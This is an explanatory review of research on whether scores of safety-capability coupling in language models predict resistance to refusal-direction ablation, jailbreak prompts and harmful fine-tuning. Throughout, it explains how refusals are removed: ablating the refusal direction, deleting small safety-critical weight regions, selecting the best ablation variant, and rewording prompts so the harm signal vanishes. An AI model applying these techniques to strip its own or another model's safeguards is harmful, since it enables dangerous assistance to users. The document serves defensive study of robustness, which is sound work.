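# Do Measures of Safety-Capability Coupling Predict Resistance to Jailbreaks and Harmful Fine-Tuning?

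## What does it mean for safety to be coupled to capability?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on what came before. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and skill, including knowledge that could help someone do harm. They then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help, such as help with building a weapon. Refusal is the main aim of the safety training in this later stage. In standard refusal training, developers show the model examples of good refusals, or pairs of answers with the better one marked, and adjust it until it favours the refusals.

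A model trained to refuse harmful requests still contains the dangerous knowledge, and people have found several cheap ways to remove the refusals. Some researchers have therefore proposed making safe behaviour depend more tightly on something else in the model, so that nobody can remove the safe behaviour alone. This dependence is called coupling. A developer who could measure it before releasing a model might hope to predict how well the model's safety will hold up under attack. Whether the measurement can predict this is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what is coupled to what.

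### Refusal inside the model

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, often billions of them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. The model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, called activation space. How far a point lies along a given direction in this space sometimes corresponds to something meaningful, such as the sentiment of the text.

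Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction of this kind for refusal. They averaged a model's activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. In all 13 open chat models they studied, the largest with 72 billion weights, removing the activations' component along the resulting direction largely stopped the model from refusing. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. They called this the refusal direction, but acknowledged that it might instead represent something like "harm" or "danger".

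A year later, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated that doubt in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They read the activations at the end of the user's instruction and at the end of the fixed formatting that follows it, just before the model starts its answer. At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly complied or wrongly refused. At the end of the formatting, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. This gave the researchers a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction. To test whether it represents harmfulness, they added a question to each prompt asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing a harmless prompt's activations along the harmfulness direction tended to flip the answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally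 left it at no.

Even "the refusal direction" is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds that they have distinct directions. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to the directions for refusals where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing innocent ones, so treating refusal as a single direction is still useful, but a coupling score built on one direction may miss part of what produces refusals.

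### Cost coupling and recognition coupling

Cost coupling is the extent to which removing safe behaviour also damages useful capability. Similarly, if a car's immobiliser shares circuits with its fuel injection, a thief who removes the immobiliser is left with a car that will not run.

Recognition coupling is the extent to which a model's internal recognition of harm leads it to refuse. A model could recognize every harmful request and still comply if that recognition didn't trigger refusal. "Recognition" here means only a measurable pattern, such as activations lying far along the harmfulness direction, and doesn't imply that the model understands harm.

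A single model can have one of these properties and lack another, as an experiment on recurrent-depth models illustrates. Such models pass the text through the same block of layers several times. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reduces the number of passes. With a single pass, the small model Ouro-1.4B-Thinking keeps 96% of its ability to detect harm, 40% of its task ability and 16% of its refusal gap, the paper's measure of refusal. The model can still detect harm but has lost most of its refusal behaviour, so recognition coupling is weak under this particular disturbance. It has also lost more than half its task ability, so removing refusal this way appears to come with substantial damage to capability. But cutting passes is a crude intervention that damages many things at once, so this result tells us little about whether another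 method could remove refusal with less damage.

### Three classes of attack

Refusal-direction ablation, which some sources call abliteration, removes the refusal direction from a model's activations or edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce activations along it. It requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers. The attacker needs the weights, or at least the ability to alter activations while the model runs, so the threat is mainly to models that anyone can download.

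An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, is an input written or optimised to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Examples include persuasive rewordings, role-play and requests disguised as programming tasks. The attacker only needs to send the model text, which any user can do, although some automated methods use a model's weights to search for effective inputs.

Harmful fine-tuning is further training on harmful examples until the safe behaviour is gone. It requires either the model's weights or access to a commercial service that lets customers train a company's model on their own data. An attacker who has the weights also controls every training setting and can try again as often as the budget allows.

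Researchers usually report the result of an attack as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which a judge, normally another language model, decides that the attacked model complied. The rate depends on the model's instructions and the number of attempts. Arditi and colleagues measured 22.6% for ablation on a Llama 2 model with its default safety instructions and 79.9% without them. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried 96 variants of ablation on a model with a defence against fine-tuning, and counted a request as broken if any variant worked. The rate on one set of requests was 93%, compared with 5% for a single variant picked at random. The rate also doesn't measure whether the attack damaged the model's capability, so studies of cost coupling need a utility bound as well, a rule that counts an attack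 only if the model keeps a stated share of its capability.

### From coupling to resistance

The idea of protecting safety by making it hard to remove is older than today's chatbots. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed training models so that adapting them to a harmful task would be harder than starting from scratch, while useful adaptation stayed easy. When they tried this on a small language model, it largely prevented the model from learning to identify people's gender without making it worse at classifying their professions. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) went further with SEAM, a method that trains a chat model so that learning harmful tasks damages its performance on benign ones. They describe the outcome as "a no-win situation for adversaries", because the model stays safe under weak attacks and becomes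 useless under strong ones.

Set out in steps, the argument from cost coupling runs as follows:

1. The attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable.
2. Removing the safe behaviour damages capability.
3. No attack available to the attacker avoids that damage.
4. So the attacker fails.

The opening premise is mostly reasonable, but Kuo and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep an untouched copy of the model for ordinary work and send only the harmful requests to the damaged one. The damage therefore deters the attacker only if it reduces capability at the harmful task itself.

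Premise 3 is the weak one because it extends premise 2, which covers only the attacks people have tried, to every possible attack. Henderson and colleagues describe the attacker as searching a set of procedures F for the one that works best. For each procedure f, H(f) is the harmful compliance it achieves and U(f) is the share of capability that survives it. The defence holds only if no f in F makes both H(f) and U(f) high. Measuring how much capability is lost to an attack gives U(f) for one or a few procedures, but the attacker can use another. Henderson and colleagues included simple fine-tuning and a search over its settings in F, and left more advanced procedures to future work.

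For models with ordinary safety training, premise 3 is false. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, its score fell only from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on school mathematics problems. Only TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently across models (from 61.8 to 59.5 for Llama 3), perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are similar to topics that models refuse to discuss.

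How much capability a model loses also depends on how its refusal is removed. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, removed refusal from the same two models by several methods, all of which brought harmful compliance close to the top of the scale. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, their Llama model scored 71.7 beforehand, 49.5 after harmful fine-tuning on example answers, and 72.0 after ablation. A researcher who had measured only the fine-tuning would have concluded that removing safety greatly reduces capability, but an attacker would have chosen ablation and avoided the loss. Neither study used a model with a defence designed to make removing refusal reduce capability. The studies therefore show that refusal training does not automatically produce this coupling, but they leave open whether a developer can train it in.

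The argument from recognition coupling has the same shape:

1. The attacker wants the model to comply with a harmful request.
2. Whenever the model internally registers harm, it refuses.
3. Under attack, the model still registers the harm.
4. So the model refuses, and the attacker fails.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a training method on this reasoning. They found that many jailbreaks work by suppressing activation along the refusal direction, the harmfulness direction or both, and trained models to activate the two directions together on harmful material. An attacker who wants to suppress refusal must then also suppress the model's recognition of harm. The method is meant to defend against attackers who can only send prompts.

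The third premise is again the weak one. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks using optimised suffixes or ready-made templates often leave the harmfulness signal in place, but that persuasive rewordings can turn it negative, so that the model represents the request as harmless. Coupling refusal to the signal doesn't help in that case, because the signal no longer marks the request as harmful. Chua and colleagues likewise acknowledge that requests disguised as code barely register as harmful in the models they tested and remain the hardest for their method to stop.

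An attacker with access to the weights can break premise 2 instead, by disconnecting refusal from the recognition of harm while leaving the recognition intact. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept harmful instructions, its harmfulness signal on those instructions hardly changed. Kabir and Tiganj similarly found that, after reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, models still rated requests as policy violations while fulfilling them. Instructing the models to reflect on safety first reduced the harmfulness of their answers (on a scale from 1 to 5) from 5.0 to 1.0 in Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 in Llama. Kabir and Tiganj take this as a sign that the surviving recognition can still steer behaviour. The Qwen result supports this interpretation, but the Llama result is less convincing because harmfulness fell just as far, from 4.9 to 2.5, in a Llama model fine-tuned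 on harmful answers, whose explicit judgements of harm had collapsed.

The two kinds of coupling may even conflict. Chua and colleagues changed only the harmfulness and refusal directions, to preserve capability, and found that fine-tuning easily undoes the changes. They attribute this to how little the changes affect the rest of the model. If they are right, the same design that keeps a model's cost coupling low could give it a very high score on recognition coupling.

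### Predictive validity

Predictive validity is the degree to which a measurement predicts an outcome that is measured later and independently. A university entrance exam, for example, has predictive validity only if applicants who score higher go on to do better at university, however good the theory behind the exam. To test whether a measure of coupling has predictive validity, researchers would score a range of models, then attack them all and see whether those with higher scores resist the attacks better.

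A plausible mechanism cannot replace that comparison. The mechanism may be real but matter less than other differences between models, such as how thoroughly each developer trained refusal. It may protect against one class of attack but not others. Recognition coupling, for example, seems to be irrelevant once the attacker can retrain the model. The score may also track the mechanism only in the models that researchers used to develop the score.

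*When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) shows that static checks, which read a model's outputs or activations without perturbing the model, can miss its vulnerability to attack. Jiang and colleagues took three small safety-trained models and made an altered version of each that refuses as before but complies when its internal state is shifted slightly. On direct harmful requests, the altered models did at least as well as the originals, and a classifier reading the activations separated refusals from compliant answers almost perfectly in both. However, small optimised disturbances of the activations produced harmful compliance on 54 to 86% of prompts in the altered models, against 3 to 48% in the originals. Harmful fine-tuning brought the altered models to high compliance within 5 steps, compared with 10 to 25 for the originals. Jiang and colleagues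 built these models on purpose and do not claim that ordinary training produces them, so the result shows that static checks can fail but not how often they do. It also concerns general safety checks rather than coupling scores in particular.

The word "independently" in the definition also matters. One natural way to measure cost coupling is to ablate the refusal direction and see how much capability the model loses. If the later attack is also an ablation, and counts as successful only if the model keeps enough utility, the score and the outcome measure nearly the same thing. They will agree, but the developer can't infer anything from that agreement about resistance to jailbreak prompts or harmful fine-tuning.

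## How is coupling measured?

Researchers developed most candidate coupling scores for other purposes, such as explaining why safety training is fragile. Nobody designed them as a set, and two of them can give opposite results for the same model. Nearly all require access to the model's weights or activations, so an outsider cannot compute them for a model available only through a chat interface.

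### Capability lost per unit of refusal removed

The most direct measure of cost coupling is a ratio. Let U₀ and U₁ be a model's scores on a capability test before and after an evaluator removes its refusals, and let R₀ and R₁ be the shares of harmful requests it refuses before and after. Then:

cost = (U₀ − U₁) / (R₀ − R₁)

If a model's capability test score falls from 70 to 61 while its refusal rate falls from 95% to 5%, it loses 0.1 points of capability for each percentage point of refusal lost. The evaluator needs the model's weights, a capability test and a set of harmful requests.

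The ratio's main weakness is that it depends on the attack as well as the model. For Kabir and Tiganj's Llama model, for instance, the ratio is high under harmful fine-tuning and zero under ablation. The ratio is also unstable when its denominator is small, either because the model seldom refused before the attack or because the attack barely reduced refusals.

When the method is ablation, some geometry shows where a cost could come from. Let h be an activation and r the refusal direction, written as a vector of length 1. The dot product r·h is how far h lies along r, and ablation subtracts that part:

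h′ = h − (r·h) r

Suppose that some capability, such as arithmetic, relies on a signal along another direction c, also of length 1. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is r·c, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the cosine is 0.6, a signal of size s along c has a component of 0.6s along r. Ablation removes that component, so the squared size of the signal falls by 36%, from s² to 0.64s². In general, the share of the squared signal that ablation removes is the square of the cosine, so with a cosine of 0.1 it removes only 1%.

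Removing 36% of a signal may not reduce the capability by 36%, because the model may have copies of the signal elsewhere or later layers may amplify what is left. A broad capability also probably doesn't lie along one direction, so evaluators use test scores for U₀ and U₁ instead of calculating the loss from angles.

The same geometry shows how a badly estimated refusal direction can inflate the apparent capability loss. Suppose the true refusal direction r is at right angles to c, so that removing refusal need not reduce capability, but the evaluator estimates it as 0.8r + 0.6c, which also has length 1. Ablating this estimate removes 64% of the squared refusal signal and 36% of the squared capability signal, whereas ablating r would remove all of the former and none of the latter. The error raises the numerator of the ratio and lowers the denominator, so a model with no cost coupling appears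 to have a good deal of it.

The estimated refusal direction can include unrelated features because evaluators find it by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. If the harmful prompts are mostly short commands and the harmless ones are long questions, the estimate will also capture how the model represents length and phrasing. Using too few prompts adds random error. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a random error has an average squared cosine of only 1/4,000 with any given direction, so ablating it does little harm to any particular capability. But the error also makes the estimate less aligned with the true refusal direction, so ablation leaves some refusal in place. This shrinks the measured drop in refusal, which is the denominator of the coupling ratio. If the evaluator then ablates more aggressively to remove the remaining refusal, this can damage the model's capabilities.

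Results varied widely across the ablation variants that Kuo and colleagues tried. On AdvBench, a common set of harmful test requests, a model protected by SEAM complied with 4% of requests under a random variant and 84% under the variant that had worked best on a separate validation set. The variants differ in layer and strength, so this is not a pure test of estimation error, but it shows that the denominator of the cost ratio could vary by a factor of about twenty on one model. A sensible evaluator would compute the ratio only for ablations that remove refusal and report the lowest one.

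### Overlap between safety weights and capability weights

An evaluator could also look for coupling in the weights, without committing to one attack, by checking whether the weights that matter for safety also matter for everything else. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) made an influential early attempt in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They used importance scores from pruning, a way of shrinking models by deleting the weights that matter least, to find the weights that matter most for refusal.

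One of these scores, called SNIP, uses the model's loss L, a number that is lower the more probable the model finds the desired response. For a weight W_ij, it is the average over a set of examples of:

|W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij|

The derivative measures how quickly the loss changes as the weight changes, so the product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Another score, Wanda, multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of the activations that pass through it, and needs no derivatives. Wei and colleagues computed the scores once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instruction-following. They then took the top q% of weights for safety and excluded any that were also in the top p% for utility, their term for general capability:

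S(p, q) = S_safety(q) − S_utility(p)

An overlap score follows directly, as the share of the top safety weights that are also top utility weights.

They did something similar with ranks, the simple components that add up to a weight matrix. They found the components that most affect the model's refusals, then isolated the part at right angles to those that most affect its ordinary answers. If Π_s and Π_u are the projections onto the important output directions for safety and utility, and I is the identity matrix, the part to remove from a weight matrix W is (I − Π_u) Π_s W.

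In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models, the safety-only regions made up about 3% of the weights and 2.5% of the ranks. Removing them raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six standard tests stayed largely intact. Wei and colleagues proposed the sparsity of these regions as a measure of brittleness. By this measure, Llama 2's safety is only loosely coupled to its capability.

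Computing the measure requires the model's weights and examples of both kinds of behaviour, and SNIP also requires derivatives. The measure's main weakness is that it depends on the researchers' choices. Wei and colleagues searched over values of p and q from 0.1 to 90, so the 3% is the size of a region that separated the two behaviours well. They also counted an attack as successful whenever the response lacked typical refusal phrases, which would count some evasive or useless answers as successes.

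The weights a method picks out might also depend on which harmful requests are used. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this for four methods of finding safety regions, including Wei and colleagues' two scores. They ran each method on ten datasets and divided the number of components that appeared in all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one. This ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 if the regions are identical.

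| Method and model | Overlap of ten safety regions | Overlap after removing utility components |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP, Llama 2 7B | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Wanda, Llama 2 7B | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
| SafeNeuron (rows or columns of weights), Llama 2 7B | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| NLSR (weights in a small add-on to the model), Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |

The ranges reflect different thresholds. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published results for a fourth method, which defines safety regions as whole layers.

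Ten-way overlap is a strict test, since one unusual dataset shrinks the intersection and enlarges the union. The figures are still far above chance, because ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have practically nothing in common. So the methods find something stable, but much of it seems to be shared with ordinary capability. The agreement falls sharply once the utility components are removed, and Wei and colleagues' sparsity measure counts the safety-only part that remains. That measure could still be reliable if each dataset picked out about 3% of the weights, even if the weights themselves differed. Li and colleagues' overlaps show how much the regions' locations vary, but not whether their size is stable.

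### Overlap between subspaces

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) compares the changes that different kinds of training make to whole weight matrices, rather than to individual weights. If a matrix is W₀ before training and W₁ after it, the update is Δ = W₁ − W₀. Singular value decomposition breaks the update into directions ordered by how much of the change they account for. The leading directions span a subspace, much as two directions span a plane in ordinary space.

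They used two measures. The energy-kept ratio is the share of an update that lies within a candidate safety subspace, which they took from the leading k directions of the update produced by alignment or safety training. If P_k is the projection onto that subspace and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, the ratio is:

E_k(Δ) = ‖P_k Δ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Mode subspace overlap (MSO) compares the leading subspaces of two updates. Let Q_V and Q_W be matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, with k_V and k_W columns. Then:

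MSO = ‖Q_Vᵀ Q_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W)

The overlap between two subspaces is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if the smaller one lies entirely within the larger. Two random subspaces of dimensions k_V and k_W in a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k_V, k_W)/d. For example, the expected overlap is 0.05 for random subspaces of 100 and 200 dimensions in a 4,000-dimensional space.

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of five small Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems and on harmful answers. The harmful updates were not concentrated in the directions that safety training had changed, which is evidence against safety having its own subspace. For both harmful and mathematical updates, the energy-kept ratio rose with the number of directions, just as it did for random subspaces. Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but harmful fine-tuning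 overlapped most with mathematical fine-tuning, not with alignment. In models that the researchers had tuned specifically for safety, the mathematical update was closer to the safety update than the harmful update was.

Similarly, the activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the apparent safety subspace is a set of directions in which any training is especially effective. As evidence, they report that keeping only the part of each update in the leading alignment directions had a larger effect on both mathematics and harmfulness than keeping only the part in an equal number of random directions.

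In the aligned Llama 2 model, however, the leading directions seem to matter more for harmfulness than for mathematics. When half the directions were kept, harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.61 for the leading directions and about 2.1 for random ones, while accuracy in mathematics was 26% and 25%. This is some evidence against the claim that the leading directions amplify both alike, though it doesn't show that there is a separate safety subspace.

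The measures require the weights from before and after safety training, plus enough computing power to fine-tune copies of the model. Their main weakness as coupling scores is that a large overlap can hide a small but important difference.

### Separable or entangled?

Wei and colleagues' result suggests that safety can be removed without much harm to a model's other abilities, but Ponkshe and colleagues' result suggests that safety and those abilities are closely linked. Both teams studied the aligned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, so differences between models can't explain the whole conflict, but the teams measured different properties.

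Wei and colleagues looked for a small part of a finished model whose deletion would destroy refusal but spare capability, and they deliberately excluded everything that capability relies on. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether different kinds of training change the model in different directions, and looked mainly at the largest changes. A high overlap between those changes does not rule out the kind of part that Wei and colleagues looked for. If two updates each have 100 leading directions and share 97 of them, their MSO is at least 0.97, but the three remaining directions could be all an attacker needs to delete.

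Ponkshe and colleagues describe their findings as compatible with the existence of refusal directions, which are directions in a particular model along which its refusals are easy to control. They dispute the stronger claim that safety has its own stable subspace, which a defender could isolate and protect during further training. Their view is supported by Wei and colleagues, who froze the safety-critical weights during fine-tuning and found that the model resisted only minor modifications, perhaps because training created new routes around the old safety mechanism. Safety can therefore be easy to remove without having a fixed location that a defender could protect.

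Neither study shows that attacking an entangled model reduces its capability. MSO has no sign, so it cannot distinguish updates that help each other from updates that work against each other. Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a mixture of mathematics and some harmful answers. Despite the overlap, the aligned Llama 2 model lost much of its safety, with harmfulness rising from 1.74 to 3.08, while its accuracy in mathematics rose from 20% to 30%. The gain is unsurprising because the training included mathematics, but it shows that "entangled" in this sense is not the same as cost coupling.

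### Gradients that pull in opposite directions

A measure based on gradients does have a sign. The gradient of a loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to every weight, and fine-tuning repeatedly moves the weights a small step against it. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on benign ones. The score is the cosine between them:

cos(g_h, g_b) = (g_h · g_b) / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖)

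Let g_h and g_b be the gradients of the harmful-task loss and the benign loss. One step of size η against g_h changes the benign loss by approximately −η (g_h · g_b). If the cosine between the gradients is negative, the benign loss rises, so learning to give harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. If the cosine is zero, performance on ordinary tasks is unaffected, and if it is positive, performance improves. SEAM trains models to make this cosine negative. The evaluator needs the weights, examples of both kinds of task and enough memory to compute gradients, but doesn't need to fine-tune the model.

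The main weakness is that the score describes only the first small step. An attacker will take many steps, and the gradients change as the weights move. The cosine also leaves out the sizes of the gradients, so two strongly opposed gradients can do little damage if either is tiny. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that opposing gradients in SEAM may also do too little damage when an attacker trains for only a few steps, so they added another term to the training loss to prolong the attack. An attacker may train on harmful tasks whose gradients are quite different from those the evaluator sampled. Ablation doesn't follow a gradient, so there is no obvious reason for the cosine to predict how well a model resists it.

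### Alignment of the harmfulness and refusal directions

Recognition coupling requires a link between two internal signals, and the simplest score is the angle between their directions. Researchers usually find such directions by subtracting averages, as Arditi and colleagues did, a method called a difference of means. For a set of prompts D⁺ with some property and a set D⁻ without it, the direction at layer ℓ and token position t is:

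v = normalise( mean of h(x) over D⁺ − mean of h(x) over D⁻ )

Here h(x) is the activation for prompt x at that layer and position, and normalising scales the result to length 1. Chua and colleagues used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts for both directions and read the activations at the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues. The coupling score at each layer is the cosine v_harm · v_ref. It requires the model's activations and two sets of prompts, and takes very little compute.

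In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the cosine peaks around layer 12 of 32 and is much lower between layers 20 and 28. An evaluator would therefore call the model tightly coupled after looking only at layer 12, but would call the two signals nearly independent after looking only at layer 27. Averaging over layers would hide this difference, so a study would have to choose its layers before seeing how the models respond to attack.

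The angle between the harm-recognition and refusal directions doesn't measure how much refusal depends on recognizing harm. A high cosine could mean that recognition leads to refusal, or that the layer hasn't yet separated the two. Since both directions come from the same sets of prompts, any incidental difference between the sets, such as topic or tone, will also raise the cosine. A low cosine doesn't rule out dependence, because a later layer can take a signal along one direction as input and produce output along a perpendicular one. Refusal could therefore depend entirely on recognition even when the cosine is zero.

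An evaluator can test dependence by changing one signal and measuring the other. Zhao and colleagues found that pushing activations along the harmfulness direction can make a model refuse. The increase in refusal per unit of push would be a more direct coupling score than the cosine. When they removed the formatting tokens that follow a request, refusals of harmful instructions fell from 96% to 59% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and by 15 to 17 percentage points in a Llama 2 and a Qwen2 model. The wording of the requests was the same, so the drop suggests that part of the link between recognition and refusal forms after the model has read the request.

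### Recognition and refusal writing

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) traced that link through the model's components. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's activations separately. Each module adds its output, called an update, to a running total called the residual stream.

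To measure recognition, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using a single module's update u. The probe computes σ(w·u + b), where w and b are learned and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

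To measure refusal, they took the residual stream h at some point in the model and worked out what score z the model would give each possible next token if it had to answer from there. With R a set of tokens typical of refusals and C a set typical of compliance, the refusal evidence is:

RES(h) = log Σ_{r in R} exp(z_r) − log Σ_{c in C} exp(z_c)

A module's refusal writing score (RWS) is the RES after the module's update minus the RES before it. The average RWS on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones shows whether the module promotes refusal specifically in response to harm.

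Weng and colleagues then gave each prompt a perception score P and a decision score D:

P = average over selected attention layers of (s − μ) / σ_s

D = average over selected MLP layers of RWS

Here s is the raw output of the layer's probe, and μ and σ_s are its mean and standard deviation on the training prompts.

In a comparison of 18 models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, the AUC for distinguishing harmful prompts did not systematically increase, so the raw models could already recognize them. But refusal writing by the MLPs increased in all 18. This suggests that safety training mostly adds a response to something the model already recognizes, which is what recognition coupling is supposed to capture.

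P and D do not by themselves measure coupling, because both could be high on harmful prompts without D depending on P. They are also hard to compare between models. Weng and colleagues choose the layers and standardise the probe outputs separately for each model, so a P of 1 in one model is not equivalent to a P of 1 in another. They also caution that zero is not a general threshold for refusal. Computing the scores requires labelled prompts and full access to the model's activations and output weights.

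Their intervention experiments come closer to measuring dependence. The researchers copied attention updates from a harmful prompt into the model's processing of a matching harmless prompt and measured the change in final refusal evidence, T. They then repeated the copying while restoring the harmless prompt's own updates in selected later MLPs, and measured how much of that change disappeared, B. The fraction B/T estimates how much of the effect of recognition passes through those MLPs. For copying in this direction, B/T was 82% in Gemma 4 (12B) and 65% in Qwen3 (8B), but only 19% in Qwen3.5 (9B).

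The models' behaviour also differed. Copying the attention updates raised the number of harmless prompts that Gemma 4 refused from 14 to 58 out of 100, and restoring the MLP updates brought it back to 16. Qwen3.5 refused 29 prompts both before and after the copying. Recognition may be weakly coupled to refusal in Qwen3.5, or the chosen layers may have missed those through which recognition affects refusal. The choice of layers clearly matters in some models, such as Qwen3, where restoring a random set of later MLPs blocked only 30% of the effect, compared with 65% for the selected set. In Gemma 4, a random set blocked 74%, nearly as much as the selected set.

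### Repeatability across layers, prompts and seeds

A score must be roughly repeatable to predict anything. Weng and colleagues tested this most extensively, recomputing refusal writing in three models with four different vocabularies of refusal and compliance tokens. In all 12 combinations, the MLPs wrote more refusal after assistant training than before, and in 11 they wrote more than the attention modules did.

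The sizes were much less stable. Total refusal writing by the MLPs in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 ranged from 7.2 to 16.7 depending on the vocabulary. The Llama 3.1 model had the lowest total of the three models with three of the vocabularies and the highest with the fourth. This doesn't undermine Weng and colleagues' claims about which modules write refusal, but a prediction about which model will resist attack depends on the ranking.

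The results for layers also depend on the prompt format. Using each assistant model's normal conversation format, Weng and colleagues found that the median share of positive refusal writing in the last quarter of the MLP layers rose from 23% to 64% after assistant training. When they gave six pairs of models identical plain text, total refusal writing still rose in every pair, but the share in the last quarter rose in only two pairs.

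Ponkshe and colleagues' ranking of overlaps is more stable. In all five models, harmful fine-tuning and alignment were not the most similar pair at any layer. The pattern also held in a model trained for safety by a different method, and changing the harmless prompts did not alter the conclusion about activations. Chua and colleagues found the same general structure in five model families for the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the cosine in one model would change with a new sample of prompts. There seem to be no comparable checks for the gradient cosine.

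The largest gap is in testing across random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a computation, such as which examples a program samples or the order in which a model sees its training data. Li and colleagues sampled Wei and colleagues' original dataset with five seeds and averaged the overlaps, which accounts for variation from sampling. But Wei and colleagues and Weng and colleagues measured models that others had already trained, so we can't tell from their results how much a score would change if a developer repeated the same safety training with a new seed. If two runs of one training method differ as much as two different methods do, a coupling score from a single run can't reliably rank the methods.

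## What do the main safety training methods do to coupling?

To test whether coupling predicts resistance, researchers need models that differ in coupling, and the obvious way to get them is to train models by different methods. A method's loss shows what it is designed to change, but researchers have to measure its side effects. The four methods that matter most here are standard refusal training, circuit breakers, TAR and SEAM. Only SEAM's loss includes a measure of cost coupling.

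### Standard refusal training

The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect harmful requests x, write a refusal y⁺ for each one, and train the model to make those refusals more probable. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after request x, the loss is:

L_SFT = −average of log π(y⁺ | x)

In preference training, developers also supply a harmful answer y⁻ to each request. One widely used version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the training, π₀:

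L_DPO = −average of log σ( k [ log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

The term in square brackets measures how far training has shifted the odds from the harmful answer towards the refusal, and k sets how strongly that shift affects the loss. Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so the term is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If k is 0.1 and training multiplies the odds of refusal by about 22,000, the term is 10 and the loss falls to 0.31.

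Both losses depend only on the probabilities of whole answers, so any coupling they produce is a by-product. A model could reach the same low loss whether its refusals depend on a thorough internal judgement of harm or on a few suspicious words, and whether the parts that produce refusals are entangled with its other abilities or separate from them.

Refusal training does seem to produce recognition coupling, judging by the rise in refusal writing that Weng and colleagues found after assistant training, although assistant training teaches much more than refusal. Refusal training doesn't seem to produce cost coupling, at least under ablation. Arditi and colleagues found only tiny losses. Similarly, when Kuo and colleagues ablated an undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, its MMLU score fell from 68.0 to 67.0.

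### Circuit breakers

A model that has learned to refuse can still write the harmful answer once an attacker gets past the refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, therefore trained models to break down when they start on such an answer. Their main version works as follows:

1. Assemble two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful answers. For models that already refuse well, the developers delete the requests that came before those answers, since the requests would trigger refusals and keep the model out of the state they want to disrupt. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, innocent requests that sound harmful and, for Llama 3, some refusals.
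2. Run each text through the frozen original model and a trainable copy, and read the activations of both at a few chosen layers.
3. Adjust the copy so that its activations on harmful answers move away from the original ones while its activations on the retain set stay where they were.

Let h₀ be the original model's activations and h the copy's, with x_s a text from the circuit breaker set and x_r one from the retain set. The loss is:

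L = c_s · max(0, cos(h(x_s), h₀(x_s))) + c_r · ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖

The first term reaches zero when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, and the maximum stops training from pushing them past that angle. The second term is a distance. During training, c_s falls to half its starting value while c_r rises from zero to that same value.

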